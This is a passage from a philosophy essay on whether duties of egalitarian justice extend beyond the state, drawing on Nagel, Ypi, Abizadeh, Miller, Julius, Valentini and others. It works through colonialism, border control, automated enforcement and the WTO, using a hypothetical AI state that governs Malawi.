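In *Associative Duties, Global Justice, and the Colonies*, Ypi, Goodin and Barry (2009) defend the wider comparison. They accept for the sake of argument that egalitarian duties hold only within a political association, but argue that a colony and its ruler form one, so the duties cover both populations. They add that the vast majority of countries have at some time had a colonial relation with another. Mráz observes that this line of criticism mainly disputes Nagel's account of the facts and can be accepted without rejecting his principles.

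The argument uses two explanations of why fellow citizens have special duties, both set out in *Reading Notes*, a student's notes for a philosophy course. One is coercion, the basis of Blake's theory. Colonial governments taxed and punished their subjects, and a colonial law that contradicted the ruling country's law was void. The harsher rules imposed on the colonised did not put them in a separate association from the colonisers. Black and white people in the segregated American South also lived under different rules, but they belonged to the same racist state.

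The other explanation is cooperation, which colonial rule also involved. Colonies had comprehensive systems of rules that most people knew and many followed without a policeman present. Their inhabitants produced goods that people in the ruling country enjoyed, and Britain and India fought on the same side in the Second World War. The terms of colonial cooperation were unfair, but if cooperation created duties of justice only when its terms were fair, a ruler could escape the duty to share fairly by imposing unfair terms.

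The comparison with the American South does not fully answer a defender of the narrow view. British India had its own budget, and no official asked a Bengali farmer to uphold Britain's income tax. The defender might say that she could demand a justification for the law of India, but not for how Britain divided its wealth among the British.

India did not choose to keep its finances separate, so this reply is weak. Britain decided how to divide the two budgets and which costs fell on India. That decision was one of the rules the cultivator had to live under, and it affected her prospects at least as much as the salt tax did. If she could ask why she should accept the tax, she could ask the same about the division. Any answer has to compare her position with that of people on the British side, so the wider comparison seems right even on Nagel's own terms.

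Ypi, Goodin and Barry see no moral difference between direct colonial rule and indirect rule, in which the ruling country left most matters to local chiefs or princes but kept final authority. They extend the point to puppet governments, arguing that a state that installs one and then leaves is still, in effect, a co-author of that government's edicts.

Their conclusion implies that some of the colonised had duties too. If the empire was a single political association, everyone in it owed justice to everyone else. A rich merchant in Bombay would then have owed something to a poor mill-hand in Lancashire and to a labourer in Jamaica, though this sounds strange after centuries in which wealth flowed the other way. Under an AI hegemon, a wealthy businessman in Lilongwe would likewise owe something to the poor of the hegemon's own cities.

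### Leaving or ruling fairly

On one view, colonial rulers owe their subjects only withdrawal. Similarly, someone who holds a hostage owes her release. Giving her the same dinner as his own children does not make up for keeping her, which is her main complaint. When Gandhi told the British to quit India in 1942, he said that power would belong to the people of India, and was not asking for a larger share of imperial revenue.

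Ypi gives the objection a theoretical basis in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*. She argues that colonialism, whether benign or brutal, is wrong because it creates a political association that denies its members "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation". Sharing income fairly would not remove this wrong, since the colonised would still have no equal say in how to live together. The political theorist Laura Valentini disagrees. She holds that colonialism involved terrible wrongs such as murder, racism and exploitation, but that rule by outsiders adds no special wrong. If she is right, a colonial government that ended those abuses and shared wealth fairly might no longer be wronging the people it ruled.

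Moore agrees with Ypi on this point and asks us to imagine a colony that gains independence from exploitative foreign rulers but is then exploited just as much by local ones. Most people think this is an improvement, even though nobody is richer. The example is persuasive, although part of the improvement may be that people have a better chance of removing rulers who live among them. Moore also doubts that a benevolent colonial order would have been acceptable.

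Still, a ruler that ought to leave has duties for as long as it stays. A hostage-taker must feed his hostage even though he should not have one. But feeding her is only a humanitarian duty, and the reply must show that duties of equality can arise too. Suppose he holds her for thirty years, makes her obey the rules of the house and puts her to work in the family business. The business pays for his children to go to university, while hers leave school at twelve. He should free her at once, but she also has a claim on the profits, which her release would not satisfy. Colonial rule usually resembled this long captivity more than the first night of one.

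Nagel's own principles also support both duties. He thinks we owe it to people to let them help themselves collectively, so a conqueror who breaks up a functioning society wrongs its members even before imposing any laws. He also counts democracy as part of justice, so a colonial ruler that did its subjects full justice would have to give them an equal vote, and it would then no longer be ruling a colony. The ruler therefore may not deny them the vote permanently, however generously it governs. It has to leave or admit them as equals, and until then it owes them fair shares.

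### What remains after independence

Ypi, Goodin and Barry argue that a ruler cannot escape what it owes the people it ruled by leaving, for three reasons that *Reading Notes* lists. The former ruler has to make amends for having denied them self-government. It has to make up for the distributive justice it failed to provide while it ruled. It also has to share the benefits of what the two populations produced together, much as a divorcing couple must divide the house even if only one name is on the deed.

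In the invented example, the AI state owes each Malawian 27 units a year more than it gives her. If it rules for ten years without making up the difference, it owes her 270 units. An employer who underpaid his staff for ten years would still owe them back wages after closing the factory, and it is hard to see why ending colonial rule should cancel a government's debt.

These reasons support compensation, but not a continuing duty of equality. Back wages and one partner's share of a house are both definite sums. Once the AI state has paid the 270 units, plus something for the delay and for the years without self-government, these reasons do not oblige it to keep Malawian incomes in line with its own for ever. Ypi, Goodin and Barry could say that the association has not ended if the former ruler still controls what the new state depends on. That is sometimes true, but the duty then comes from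 the present control, and a country under the same control that had never been a colony could make the same claim.

### A direct ruler that claims authority

Suppose the AI state now governs Malawi directly and tells the farmer that breaking its rules is wrong, not just unwise. On Nagel's account, it then owes her egalitarian justice, even if it calls her a user or a foreign resident and never offers her citizenship. Writing a separate legal code for Malawians would not reduce what it owes her, because the state would have to justify the separation to her as well. Giving its orders through ministers in Lilongwe would not reduce it either, if the state could overrule them whenever it liked.

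She therefore has a complaint about her interest rate that she did not have when Malawi governed itself. The same government is now responsible for both her loan and the much cheaper loan of the farmer in the AI state, and it would have to justify the difference by something other than where the two women were born. She could also demand that the government leave, and a fairer interest rate would not satisfy that demand.

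## Immigration control and rule by force alone

Suppose the AI state does not govern Malawi, and the farmer's nephew applies to work in the AI state. He lives on 12 units a year and has a job offer that would pay 80. The consulate turns him down because it has filled its quota for Malawians, and if he tries to cross anyway, border guards will stop him by force. The refusal costs him far more than the salt tax cost the weaver in the colony. Yet on Nagel's view, the colonial government owed the weaver egalitarian justice, but the AI state does not owe it to the nephew.

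### Nagel's account of the border

Nagel accepts that a country's immigration policy can greatly affect people elsewhere, but he does not think this alone gives them a claim to equal treatment. In his view, a state enforces its border laws against foreigners without making those laws in their name or asking them to accept and uphold them. He therefore concludes, in a passage quoted in Pomona College class notes, that "no justification is required that explains why they should accept such discriminatory policies". He thinks the policies need only respect the human rights people have before any state exists.

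The AI state might also have a poor province and forbid a woman there to move to the capital, where she too could earn 80 units instead of 12. She would lose as much as the nephew, but the government that kept her there would also tax her, expect her to obey its laws and claim to act on her behalf. On Nagel's account, she could therefore object, as the nephew could not, that her birthplace is no reason to give her so much less.

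Nagel allows exceptions. If the Malawian police were hunting the nephew for his opinions, turning him away could violate his human rights or the duty to rescue people in danger, which is why countries make special provision for asylum. States must also avoid harming outsiders. None of these exceptions covers a healthy man who wants a better job.

The Pomona notes ask why the nephew cannot raise the complaint that a citizen could, and why he may not take a job across the border when citizens may work anywhere on their side of it. The notes also suggest that Nagel may conflate two ideas. The first is that people who uphold a set of rules are responsible for the inequalities it produces, and the second is that people who have to comply with the rules have special grounds to complain about them. Within a state the same people do both, but at a border citizens uphold the immigration laws and foreigners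 bear much of the burden. If the citizens are responsible for what their laws do, Nagel needs a further reason why they have to justify it only to one another.

Miklosi doubts that sharing responsibility for an institution should strengthen anyone's complaint against it. Suppose a chemical leak poisons some of a company's employees and some villagers downstream. Working for the company does not give the employees priority for compensation. If anything, the villagers' claim is more urgent, since they had no part in the business. Nagel can agree, because a duty to compensate people for harm differs from a duty to treat them equally. But he then has to say that the closed border only withholds a benefit from the nephew rather than harming him. That is plausible only if the AI state did not already owe him an equal chance at the job, and a cosmopolitan thinks it did.

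Miklosi also notices that Nagel wavers between saying that a state owes foreigners no justification for its border and saying that respect for their basic rights is justification enough. If the state owes the nephew even a modest justification, then a state must justify its force to the people subjected to it, whether or not it asks for their acceptance. Asking for their acceptance could then affect only how strong the justification has to be.

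### Coercion and prevention

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks the use of force is enough to give the nephew a say. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), he argues that a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and that a democracy must do so by letting them take part in the decision. A border regime coerces foreigners as well as citizens, so citizens may not settle it by themselves, just as the men of a country may not settle by themselves what its women are allowed to do.

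This argument concerns votes rather than incomes. If citizens and foreigners voted together to keep the border shut, the nephew would still be living on 12 units. But Nagel counts democracy among the things that only members of the same state can demand of one another. If Abizadeh is right, foreigners can make at least one of those demands too.

David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that Abizadeh had confused coercion with prevention. Coercion forces you to do a particular thing, while prevention stops you from doing a particular thing and leaves your other options open. A gunman who makes you drive him to the station coerces you, but a neighbour who locks her orchard only prevents you from walking there. Miller thinks that border control is normally prevention, so a state need not give a vote to everyone it keeps out.

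How much control a closed border gives a state over a would-be immigrant depends largely on his alternatives. Someone who locks the gate to the only well in a valley can make people do almost anything for water. If only one border is closed, the immigrant can still stay at home or try another country. But if he is running from the police and every other border is closed too, he is forced back to them. Guards add a threat that a locked gate does not. When they warn him that they will arrest him, they are trying to control his choice, even if he has good alternatives.

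Nagel does not have to take a side in this dispute. As Miklosi points out, Nagel agrees with Abizadeh that border control is coercive and with Miller that the state does not have to justify it to foreigners as it would to citizens. For Nagel, whether the state owes foreigners that justification depends on whether it asks them to accept the control.

### Do states ask foreigners to obey?

Criminal law supports Miklosi's view that they do. In the United States, for example, it is a crime for a foreigner to cross the border away from an official entry point. A judge who convicted the nephew of this crime would be telling him that he had done wrong, not just that the border patrol had caught him.

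Nagel could respond that a state may be entitled to use force on people who have no duty to give way to it. He never draws this distinction himself, but Miklosi finds it in the work of Allen Buchanan and other philosophers. Prisoners of war are an example. A captor can be right to confine them even if they do no wrong by escaping. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, the captor may lawfully keep them behind a fence but may not punish a recaptured prisoner for an earlier successful escape.

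Nagel's description of the border would fit a state that turned migrants back without blaming or prosecuting them, but not one that put them on trial. Even a state that put migrants on trial may not owe the nephew equality. A householder believes that burglars ought to stay out of her house, but nobody concludes that she owes them a share of her income. The AI state likewise demands only that the nephew stay out, not that he pay its taxes, respect its inheritance law or spend his life upholding its institutions. So a claim to obedience can create a duty of equality only if it covers a large part of someone's life.

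Häuser (2025), in *Essays on Migration and Legitimacy*, takes a middle position. He separates a state's claim that someone must obey its laws from its claim to make those laws in that person's name. States usually make both claims about their citizens. Häuser argues that they can, and often should, claim that migrants must obey immigration law without claiming to represent them. He borrows Kant's term "passive citizenship" for the resulting relationship, in which the state owes migrants more than minimal humanitarian help but less than many cosmopolitans demand. The state may often enforce its border without giving migrants a vote, but it cannot legitimately claim authority over refugees unless it ensures that their human rights are secure.

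This describes the nephew's position better than Nagel does, because it explains how a court can blame him for crossing while owing him less than it owes a citizen. But a hegemon could also use the distinction to demand obedience from every Malawian, deny that it represented any of them, and offer the whole country passive citizenship. Häuser's reasoning gives the hegemon little support, since he is discussing people who meet a foreign state at its border. Unlike the nephew, people under a direct ruler have no other government to govern the rest of their lives.

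### Julius's objection

If a ruler owes people equality because it asks them to accept its rule, a tyrant could escape the duty by not asking. The philosopher A. J. Julius raised this objection in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006). For example, two dictatorships might have the same taxes, police and schools, and the schools might be good for officers' children and bad for everyone else's. In the first, the dictator claims to act for the nation, and judges tell people that they ought to obey. In the second, the dictator says he takes people's money because he has the guns. On Nagel's account, a cleaner's daughter in the first dictatorship can complain that the schools are unjust. In the second, she can complain only if the dictator violates her basic rights or leaves her in severe need, so he owes her less even though he treats her no better.

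Nagel might answer that ruling people at gunpoint is a worse wrong than running unfair schools, and that this dictator's duty is to stop. But a ruler who ought to leave can still owe fair treatment while he stays, as with the hostage held for thirty years. It would be strange if the girl had grounds to object to the schools only once he claimed a right to rule.

The answer also fits badly with Nagel's view of borders. He treats pure coercion as a fault within a state but accepts it at the border, as long as the guards respect basic rights. He therefore needs to explain why it is wrong for a dictator to run a country by force without asking anyone to accept it, but permissible for a guard to keep someone out that way. The obvious explanation is that the dictator controls far more of a person's life, which is a good reason but has nothing to do with acceptance.

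Julius also proposed a view of his own. In a blog post titled *Nagel's Atlas*, Harry (2005) praised a draft of the paper for starting from Nagel's assumptions and arriving at global justice. The philosopher Chris Bertram commented that this was slightly misleading. He read the draft as saying that the demands of redistribution can grow gradually as people cooperate more across borders. On Nagel's view, those demands would be absent until a world state existed and would then immediately apply in full, which Bertram called "silly".

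### Why tyrants claim a right to rule

Nagel's defenders have replied that Julius's tyrant is unrealistic. They argue that states that coerce people also claim that those people have a duty to obey, and that any imaginary state similar enough to real ones to be relevant would do the same. Dictators hold trials, stage elections and call their critics traitors, which implies that the critics owe loyalty. If dictators do make this claim, then on Nagel's account even the worst rulers owe their subjects justice.

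Calling an organisation that claims no right to obedience a gang rather than a state would make this reply true by definition, but the cleaner's daughter would still not know what the people who run her school owe her.

A better argument is that rulers cannot manage without the claim. Suppose 10,000 market traders each owe a levy of 1 unit. Inspectors can check 1,000 traders a year, and anyone they catch pays the levy plus a fine of 5 units. A trader who cares only about money will cheat, because a one-in-ten chance of paying 6 units costs him 0.6 units on average, which is less than the levy. To deter him by force alone, the government would have to raise the fine above 9 units or check at least 1,667 traders a year. It is cheaper to convince traders that they ought to pay.

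The inspectors also need a reason to turn up for work and refuse bribes, so even a ruler who despises the public has to persuade somebody that he has a right to give orders. David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he remarked that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards by their opinions.

These considerations explain why rulers who claim nothing are so rare, but they don't answer Julius's objection, because they don't explain why such a ruler would owe his people less. A tax law with a loophole is defective even if nobody has yet had the means to use the loophole. The reply therefore saves Nagel's view from implausible conclusions about the dictators we know, but only while rulers still need people to obey them.

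### Enforcement without obedience

Governments already collect some taxes without depending on the taxpayer's conscience. When employers deduct income tax from wages, workers never receive the money and so cannot refuse to hand it over, though the government still relies on employers to comply. If the payment system took the market levy out of every sale, the government would not need honest traders or inspectors to collect it.

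The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this kind of control technological management. It changes what people are able to do, whereas law usually sets rules that people are still able to break. For example, a driver can break a speed limit unless a device stops her car from going any faster.

Suppose the AI state now rules Malawi directly and wants farmers to buy fertiliser only from approved suppliers. The farmer finds an unapproved trader who will sell her a bag for 1 unit, and the bag would add 3 units to her harvest. The state could let her buy it and then fine her 2 units, or it could block the payment.

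| | She buys and pays the fine | Her payment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the fertiliser | −1 | 0 |
| Extra harvest | +3 | 0 |
| Fine | −2 | 0 |
| Change in her income | 0 | 0 |

Either way, she ends the year where she would have been if she had never met the trader. But she can refuse to pay the fine and tell a magistrate that the rule is unfair. If she loses, a bailiff has to take her goat in front of the neighbours. If ten thousand farmers refuse, the state has to find many bailiffs or change the rule. When a payment fails, her phone shows an error message and the trader sells the bag to somebody else, so she has nothing to refuse.

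On Nagel's account, a state that fines the farmer has to justify its system to her as an equal, because it is telling her she broke a rule she should have kept. A state that blocks her payment makes no such claim, so it seems to owe her less, even though it has just as much control over her income.

The failed payment may not even count as coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the word covers both a technique for getting people to act or not act and a kind of reason for which they do so. A fine gives the farmer a reason to stay away from the trader, whereas the failed payment prevents the trade whatever her reasons. In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein attributes to John Stuart Mill an understanding of coercion in terms of sanctions, and the failed payment involves no sanction either. If justice depended on coercion in that narrow sense, a ruler could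 avoid duties of equality by making disobedience impossible instead of punishing it.

Blake's theory copes better, because the failed payment takes away her option more reliably than a fine would.

Miller's distinction between prevention and coercion gives the state another possible excuse only when the farmer still has other options, as she does after a single failed payment. Enough prevention adds up to coercion. Suppose the state wants her maize for its own depot at half the market price, so it blocks payments from every other buyer and stops her from renting a truck or warehouse space. Nobody has ordered her to sell to the depot, but the state has forced her to do so by leaving her no alternative except to let the maize rot.

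### Does the reply to Julius survive?

For now it partly does, because automatic enforcement has gaps. The farmer could pay through her cousin's phone or offer the trader a goat. To stop her, the state would have to watch people more closely, or tell them that lending a phone is wrong and punish those who do it. Telling them that would mean claiming authority again. The state also needs nurses who are kind to patients and teachers who prepare their lessons, and it cannot produce either by blocking payments. Most governments would probably keep telling people that they ought to obey.

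The state also needs people to run the system. If it depends on a few thousand engineers, it has to persuade them that it has a right to their work, or at least pay them enough that they don't care whether it does. On Nagel's view, it might then owe equality to its engineers but not to the millions of people whose accounts they control. AI could also reduce the number of engineers the state needs.

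So even if the reply holds for now, it makes the farmer's claim to equality depend on flaws in the software. As engineers fixed those flaws, the state would have less need of her obedience and less reason to ask for it. Once its control over her was complete, it might owe her only what it owes any stranger. Julius objected that a tyrant could owe his people less by being more brazen, and with automatic enforcement a ruler could achieve the same result by gaining power.

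A ruler that still asked for obedience out of habit could easily stop. Suppose the farmer's phone shows "You are not permitted to make this payment", and a government lawyer recommends changing only the wording, to "Payment unavailable". If the duty of equality depended on the claim of authority, and the state made that claim nowhere else, then after this change it would no longer owe each Malawian the 27 units a year from the earlier example.

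Nagel could sensibly say that the wording doesn't matter, because anyone who runs a whole system of rules for a population implicitly claims authority over it. The reply to Julius would then still hold under full automation. But if control is enough to imply the claim of authority, the claim no longer adds anything, and the state would owe the farmer equality because of how thoroughly it ran her life.

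### How much control is enough?

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who govern others through algorithms have to justify what they use that power for, how they use it and their right to be the ones using it. A ruler that never asks for obedience must still justify its power in these ways. But these justifications do not settle how income should be shared, and a ruler might provide all of them without bringing Malawian incomes anywhere near its own.

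Dropping the requirement that a state claim authority also makes immigration control a problem again for the political conception. If control by force were enough to create duties of equality, the AI state would owe them to the nephew as soon as a border guard stopped him. A defender of the political conception can avoid this by arguing that the duties depend on how much the state controls. The guard decides only whether the nephew may enter one country, while the direct ruler decides whether his aunt can borrow money, see a nurse or buy fertiliser, and she has no other government to turn to.

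For control by force alone to create duties of justice, it has to last, and it has to displace any other government that could be responsible for how people live. A captor controls almost everything prisoners of war do, but nobody thinks it owes them a share of its national income. Their captivity is supposed to end with the war, and their own country remains responsible for them in the meantime. If the captor kept them for life and abolished their country, it would be much harder to say that it owed them only food and shelter.

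With these additions, a direct ruler owes the farmer egalitarian justice whether or not it claims authority over her. That seems to me the right result for the political conception, but this version leaves out Nagel's explanation of equality, which appeals to the way a state enlists its members' wills. It is also open to Sangiovanni's objection to deriving equality from coercion. And because control comes in degrees, it is hard to believe that the whole duty appears at a single point. A state might run a country's banks and police but not its clinics. Bertram's reading of Julius, on which the demands of justice grow by stages, fits this situation better, although on his reading they grow with cooperation and here they would grow with control.

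The AI state could still deny that it controls the farmer. It could say that it owns a payment network, a credit database and some clinic software, and merely decides who may use them, just as it decides who may cross its border. If she can use a Malawian bank instead, this is a fair description, and the state is like the neighbour with the locked orchard. If every bank, shop and clinic in the country runs on its systems, she has no alternative, and the state controls her by deciding whether she may use them.

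## The World Trade Organization: rules that reach people through their governments

The AI state could shape much of the farmer's life without dealing with her. It could tell the Malawian government which scoring formula to write into its banking law, and Malawian banks, clinics and police would put it into effect. The closest existing example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), a body in Geneva with 166 members, including Malawi. It has no police and cannot punish individuals, but the rules governments agree on there affect what a farmer gets for her cotton and what a patient pays for medicine.

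### How a trade rule reaches a patient

Member governments negotiate the rules and adopt them by consensus, so in principle any of them can block a new agreement. A country that joins later has to accept nearly the whole existing package. One of the central rules, most-favoured-nation treatment, bars a member from charging higher tariffs on one member's goods than on another's, apart from exceptions such as regional trade deals. A government that thinks another has broken the rules can complain to a panel of trade specialists. In the first case a panel decided, Brazil and Venezuela objected to American clean-air regulations that set stricter standards for imported petrol than for domestically refined petrol. The panel agreed with them in January 1996, as Shell reports in *The Trade Stakeholders Model and Participation by Nonstate Parties*.

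Six months later the United States complained about India. Indian law allowed patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so Indian firms could copy a new drug if they found another way to make it. WTO rules gave India until 2005 to change this. In the meantime it had to accept patent applications for drugs and give some applicants exclusive rights to sell their medicines.

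India lost the case in 1997, and its parliament amended the patent law in 1999. In 2003 Indian officials used the amended law to give the Swiss company Novartis the exclusive right to sell Glivec, a leukaemia drug. A court then ordered some Indian firms to stop selling copies that cost about a tenth as much. Novartis gave the drug away to many patients, but for those who did not qualify it cost over 2,000 dollars a month. The cheap copies returned after the Indian patent office rejected Novartis's application in 2006.

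No WTO official dealt with any of these patients. The Indian parliament passed the law, Indian officials granted the rights and an Indian judge enforced them.

If a government loses a case and keeps its law, the WTO can only authorise the winner to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. This threat is far more useful to a large economy than to a small one. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and in 2009 gained the right to impose retaliation worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The United States then agreed to pay Brazilian cotton growers about 147 million dollars a year while it kept the subsidies. Malawi also grows cotton, but it buys so little from the United States that a Malawian tariff would affect few Americans.

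As of 2026, even this enforcement works only in part. The WTO's appeal court has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stall the case by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. The European Union, China, Brazil and some other members settle appeals among themselves through a substitute arrangement. The WTO already appeared to be in crisis when Langille (2023) wrote *Continuity and Change in the World Trade Organization*. Since 2025 the United States has also imposed steep tariffs that differ from country to country, which the most-favoured-nation rule forbids. Most world trade still takes place on WTO terms, but largely because governments find them useful.

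### Bargains between governments

Nagel denies that bodies like the WTO create duties of equality across borders. They act for the governments that set them up, not for the people those governments rule. Each government bargains on behalf of its own population, and the rules are whatever the governments agree on. The WTO also lacks sovereign power and relies on its members to carry out its decisions. On his view, a leukaemia patient in Mumbai can ask India to justify its patent law, because India made the law in her name, but she cannot demand the same of the WTO or of the Americans whose government brought the complaint.

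Governments bargain over treaties without the kind of background law that surrounds an ordinary contract. When a shopkeeper in Ohio signs a lease, American tax and property law limits how unequal people can become through such deals, and Americans share responsibility for that law. Nagel calls treaties "pure" contracts and points out that nothing guarantees a just result. He writes that "mere economic interaction does not trigger the heightened standards of socioeconomic justice" (quoted in Walton 2009, *Justice, Authority, and the World Order*).

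Nagel recognizes that some international bodies have more power than others. He accepts that members of the European Union lose part of their sovereignty because their national courts apply the rulings of the European Court of Justice. Other arrangements need no treaty, such as the Basel Committee, where central bankers agree on standards for banks and each then applies them at home. But he argues that in every case the officials answer to their own citizens, and nobody is responsible for social justice among all the populations together.

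Walton disputes that governments join the WTO voluntarily. He argues that a choice is not voluntary if people make it only because they have no acceptable alternative. Citizens may emigrate, but few people think this makes their obedience to the state voluntary. David Hume compared calling it voluntary to telling a man on a ship he never chose to board that he is free to jump into the sea. A country that left the WTO would lose its guarantee of equal tariff treatment, and Walton expects it would also find it harder to get international loans. If the harm of leaving makes membership of a state involuntary, it seems to make membership of the WTO involuntary too.

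Nagel can answer this, because he holds that a voluntary association differs from an authority imposed by force, however strong the reasons for joining and however much a member would lose by leaving. Walton asks what kind of authority Nagel means. If people must have authorised it, the subjects of a tyrant have no claim to justice. If it only has to claim a right to rule, a tyrant who makes no such claim owes his subjects no justice, as Julius objected, while the United Nations arguably does make such a claim about human rights. If it is any authority whose rules people cannot refuse, the WTO is one.

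Walton's point about what a state would lose by leaving has held up better for weak countries than for strong ones. He wrote in 2009 that no state had tried to withdraw. The United States has since found that it does not need to, because it can disable the appeal court, set tariffs as it likes and still trade with everyone. Malawi could do none of this, so the rules are close to compulsory for it but close to optional for the United States. The WTO therefore looks less like a sovereign than it did when Nagel wrote, but also less like an agreement among equals.

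Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, distinguishes states from global bodies differently. *A Précis of On Global Justice* (2012) summarises his theory, in which shared membership in a state is one of several grounds of justice. On his account, a state coerces people directly. Its officers can enter their homes or lock them up, and its laws determine what they own. Global bodies can reach people only through a state. Risse still thinks the trading system raises questions of justice, but not the same ones as a state.

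Whether a rule reaches people directly or through their government matters if the government has choices of its own. Using an intermediary makes no difference in itself, since a landlord who sends bailiffs evicts a tenant as surely as one who changes the locks himself. The Glivec case suggests that India did have some choices. When it allowed patents on medicines in 2005, its parliament refused to grant them for minor changes to known substances unless the changes made the drug more effective. The patent office relied on this provision to refuse Novartis a patent, India's Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 2013, and no government took the matter to the WTO. India had considerable control over how the rule affected its patients, so it makes sense to hold India mainly responsible for the result.

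### Between aid and equality

Nagel considers the idea that if sharing a state creates full duties of equality, weaker ties might create weaker duties. He shares a state with the worker in California who picks his lettuce and the New Yorker who irons his shirts, but only a trading system with the farmer in Brazil who grows his coffee and the worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer. If duties of justice varied with the strength of these ties, he would owe something to all four, but less to the two abroad.

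He calls a variable standard a natural proposal but rejects it. People who trade for mutual benefit start from basic humanity and their own interests, and he thinks only collective authority can move them from there to equal concern. In his view, trade rules have none of that authority and remain a bargain until a sovereign exists. He finds a variable standard much less plausible than either the cosmopolitan's single standard for everyone or his own two standards, one for fellow citizens and one for the rest of humanity.

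This fits poorly with what Nagel says about Europe. If states can give up part of their sovereignty to a common body, it is odd that their citizens cannot acquire part of the duties that go with sovereignty. The European Union spends about a third of its budget on reducing gaps between its regions. That is far less than a national government redistributes, but the poorer member countries receive much more per person than most poor countries receive in aid. Nagel could call this prudence or generosity, but it is at least what we would expect if duties followed a sliding scale.

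His remarks on farm subsidies raise a similar difficulty. He thinks humane concern should soften the bargaining between states, and he calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their farmers in ways that shut out producers in poor ones. But suppose the Malawian cotton grower has 13 units a year, above the minimum of 10. She has no humanitarian claim, yet the subsidy still seems to wrong her, so her complaint needs some other basis.

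In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Cohen and Sabel distinguish a weak form of statism from a strong one. The weak form holds that only fellow citizens owe one another equality, and the strong form adds that people who do not share a state owe one another nothing beyond humanitarian help. Nagel's argument about citizenship supports at most the weak form, which leaves room for duties that go beyond humanitarian help but fall short of equality. Cohen and Sabel propose duties of inclusion, which require a body that makes rules with serious consequences for people to treat each person's good as counting for something, though not necessarily equally.

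Suppose the AI state is choosing a credit-scoring formula for Malawi, and the two populations are the same size. The formulas would change incomes as follows:

| Formula | Each citizen of the AI state | Each Malawian |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest to run | +10 | −2 |
| Checked against local harvest records | +9 | +1 |
| Designed around small farmers | +4 | +3 |

A humanitarian duty rules out none of these options, because even the cheapest formula leaves Malawians with 11 units. If the difference principle applied to both populations, it would require the formula designed around small farmers. Inclusion forbids the cheapest formula, which takes 3 units from each Malawian to save each foreigner 1, but it allows the AI state to do no more than check the scores against harvest records.

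In practice, inclusion is largely a matter of procedure. People affected by a rule need some way to be heard, and the rule-makers have to give reasons that take account of them. Chilton and Davis (2012) reach a related conclusion in *Equality, Procedural Justice, and the World Trade Organization*. They warn against applying a state's principles of equality to the WTO, because the reasons for those principles may not apply there. For example, one reason to limit inequality among citizens is that the rich can otherwise dominate elections, but the WTO holds no elections. They instead defend equal procedures as protection against specific wrongs such as coercion and deception. A country with three diplomats in Geneva cannot follow dozens of meetings at once, and a larger country can easily mislead it about what it is signing.

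Inclusion is vague about how much a person's good must count. If checking harvest records gained each Malawian a hundredth of a unit, the AI state could still say that it had given her good some weight. But the idea answers Nagel's question about why anything more than humanitarian duties should apply. Someone who writes rules for other people chooses how those rules will treat them, and it is wrong to make that choice without considering their good. This reason does not have to rest on a diluted form of citizenship.

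### What justice needs institutions for

Cohen and Sabel accept, at least for the sake of argument, that equality is owed only within the state, but Abizadeh does not. Many readers have found in Rawls the argument that justice concerns the basic structure of a society, the world has no basic structure, and so justice does not apply to the world. Abizadeh replies that this confuses what principles of justice govern with whom they protect. Food hygiene law, for example, governs kitchens but protects everyone who eats, including people without kitchens.

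Whether the argument works depends on how justice needs a basic structure. As described above, Abizadeh allows that the structure may be a condition without which no demands of justice arise, or an instrument for meeting demands that already exist. He adds that it may be a part of justice itself, as an impartial judge is part of a fair trial. A defendant without an impartial judge still has a right to a fair trial, so we ought to find a judge. The lack of a world basic structure therefore excuses us only if no demands of justice can arise without one. Whether they can depends on why the basic structure matters, and Abizadeh finds three answers in Rawls.

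One answer is that these institutions set the terms on which people cooperate. Rawls observed that a long series of fair deals can produce unfair conditions. Suppose the families in a village buy and sell land honestly for fifty years, and three of them end up owning nearly all of it. The rest now have to accept whatever rent the three demand. No family did anything wrong, and no rule for individual sellers could easily have prevented this, so the village needs taxes and property laws to correct it. The basic structure is then a means of keeping conditions fair, so people who trade across borders without such institutions have a reason to create them, or the closest substitute they can if a full set is out of reach.

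A critic may reply that justice applies only among people who already cooperate on fair terms, which countries do not. Abizadeh points out that this would be perverse, because the worse a trading partner treated people, the weaker their claim to justice would become. If the critic requires only regular dealings between people, world trade involves plenty of them.

Basing justice on cooperation seems to leave out people who are too ill or disabled to contribute. Another answer avoids this problem by saying that the basic structure matters because it deeply affects people's prospects. On this view, justice might really need institutions to exist first, since an institution that does not exist affects nobody. But existing institutions also affect people across borders. A country can affect another that it never trades with, for example by poisoning a river that the other drinks from.

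It is hard to say how deep the effects must go before justice is owed. Malawi's own schools, courts and land law probably shape the farmer's life far more than anything governments agree in Geneva. A defender of the political conception could set the threshold so high that only states pass it, and Abizadeh would have to show that this was arbitrary. That would be easier to show if a hegemon set the rules, since its formula might affect the farmer more than most Malawian statutes do.

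The remaining answer is that the basic structure coerces people. Abizadeh again allows that justice might apply only where such a structure exists, but he argues that coercion already crosses borders. Blake ignores the force that states use against migrants, and Nagel excuses it for the perverse reason that nobody asks migrants to accept it. Abizadeh's result about cooperation is the most secure of his three. The other two depend on how much impact or coercion is needed for justice to apply, and a defender of the state can always require more.

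### Coercion without a coercer

In *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, Valentini accepts that principles of justice serve to justify coercion, but thinks Blake and Nagel have too narrow a view of what coercion is. In their view, a state coerces by issuing commands and punishing disobedience, much as a gunman does. She distinguishes two broader kinds of coercion.

Interactional coercion takes place between agents, which may be individuals or organised groups such as states and companies. One agent coerces another if it "foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on" the other's freedom, compared with the freedom the other would have had without the intervention, all else being equal.

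Systemic coercion comes from a system of formal or informal rules that enough people uphold. Such a system is coercive if it foreseeably and avoidably puts non-trivial constraints on the freedom of at least some agents, compared with the freedom they would have without the system.

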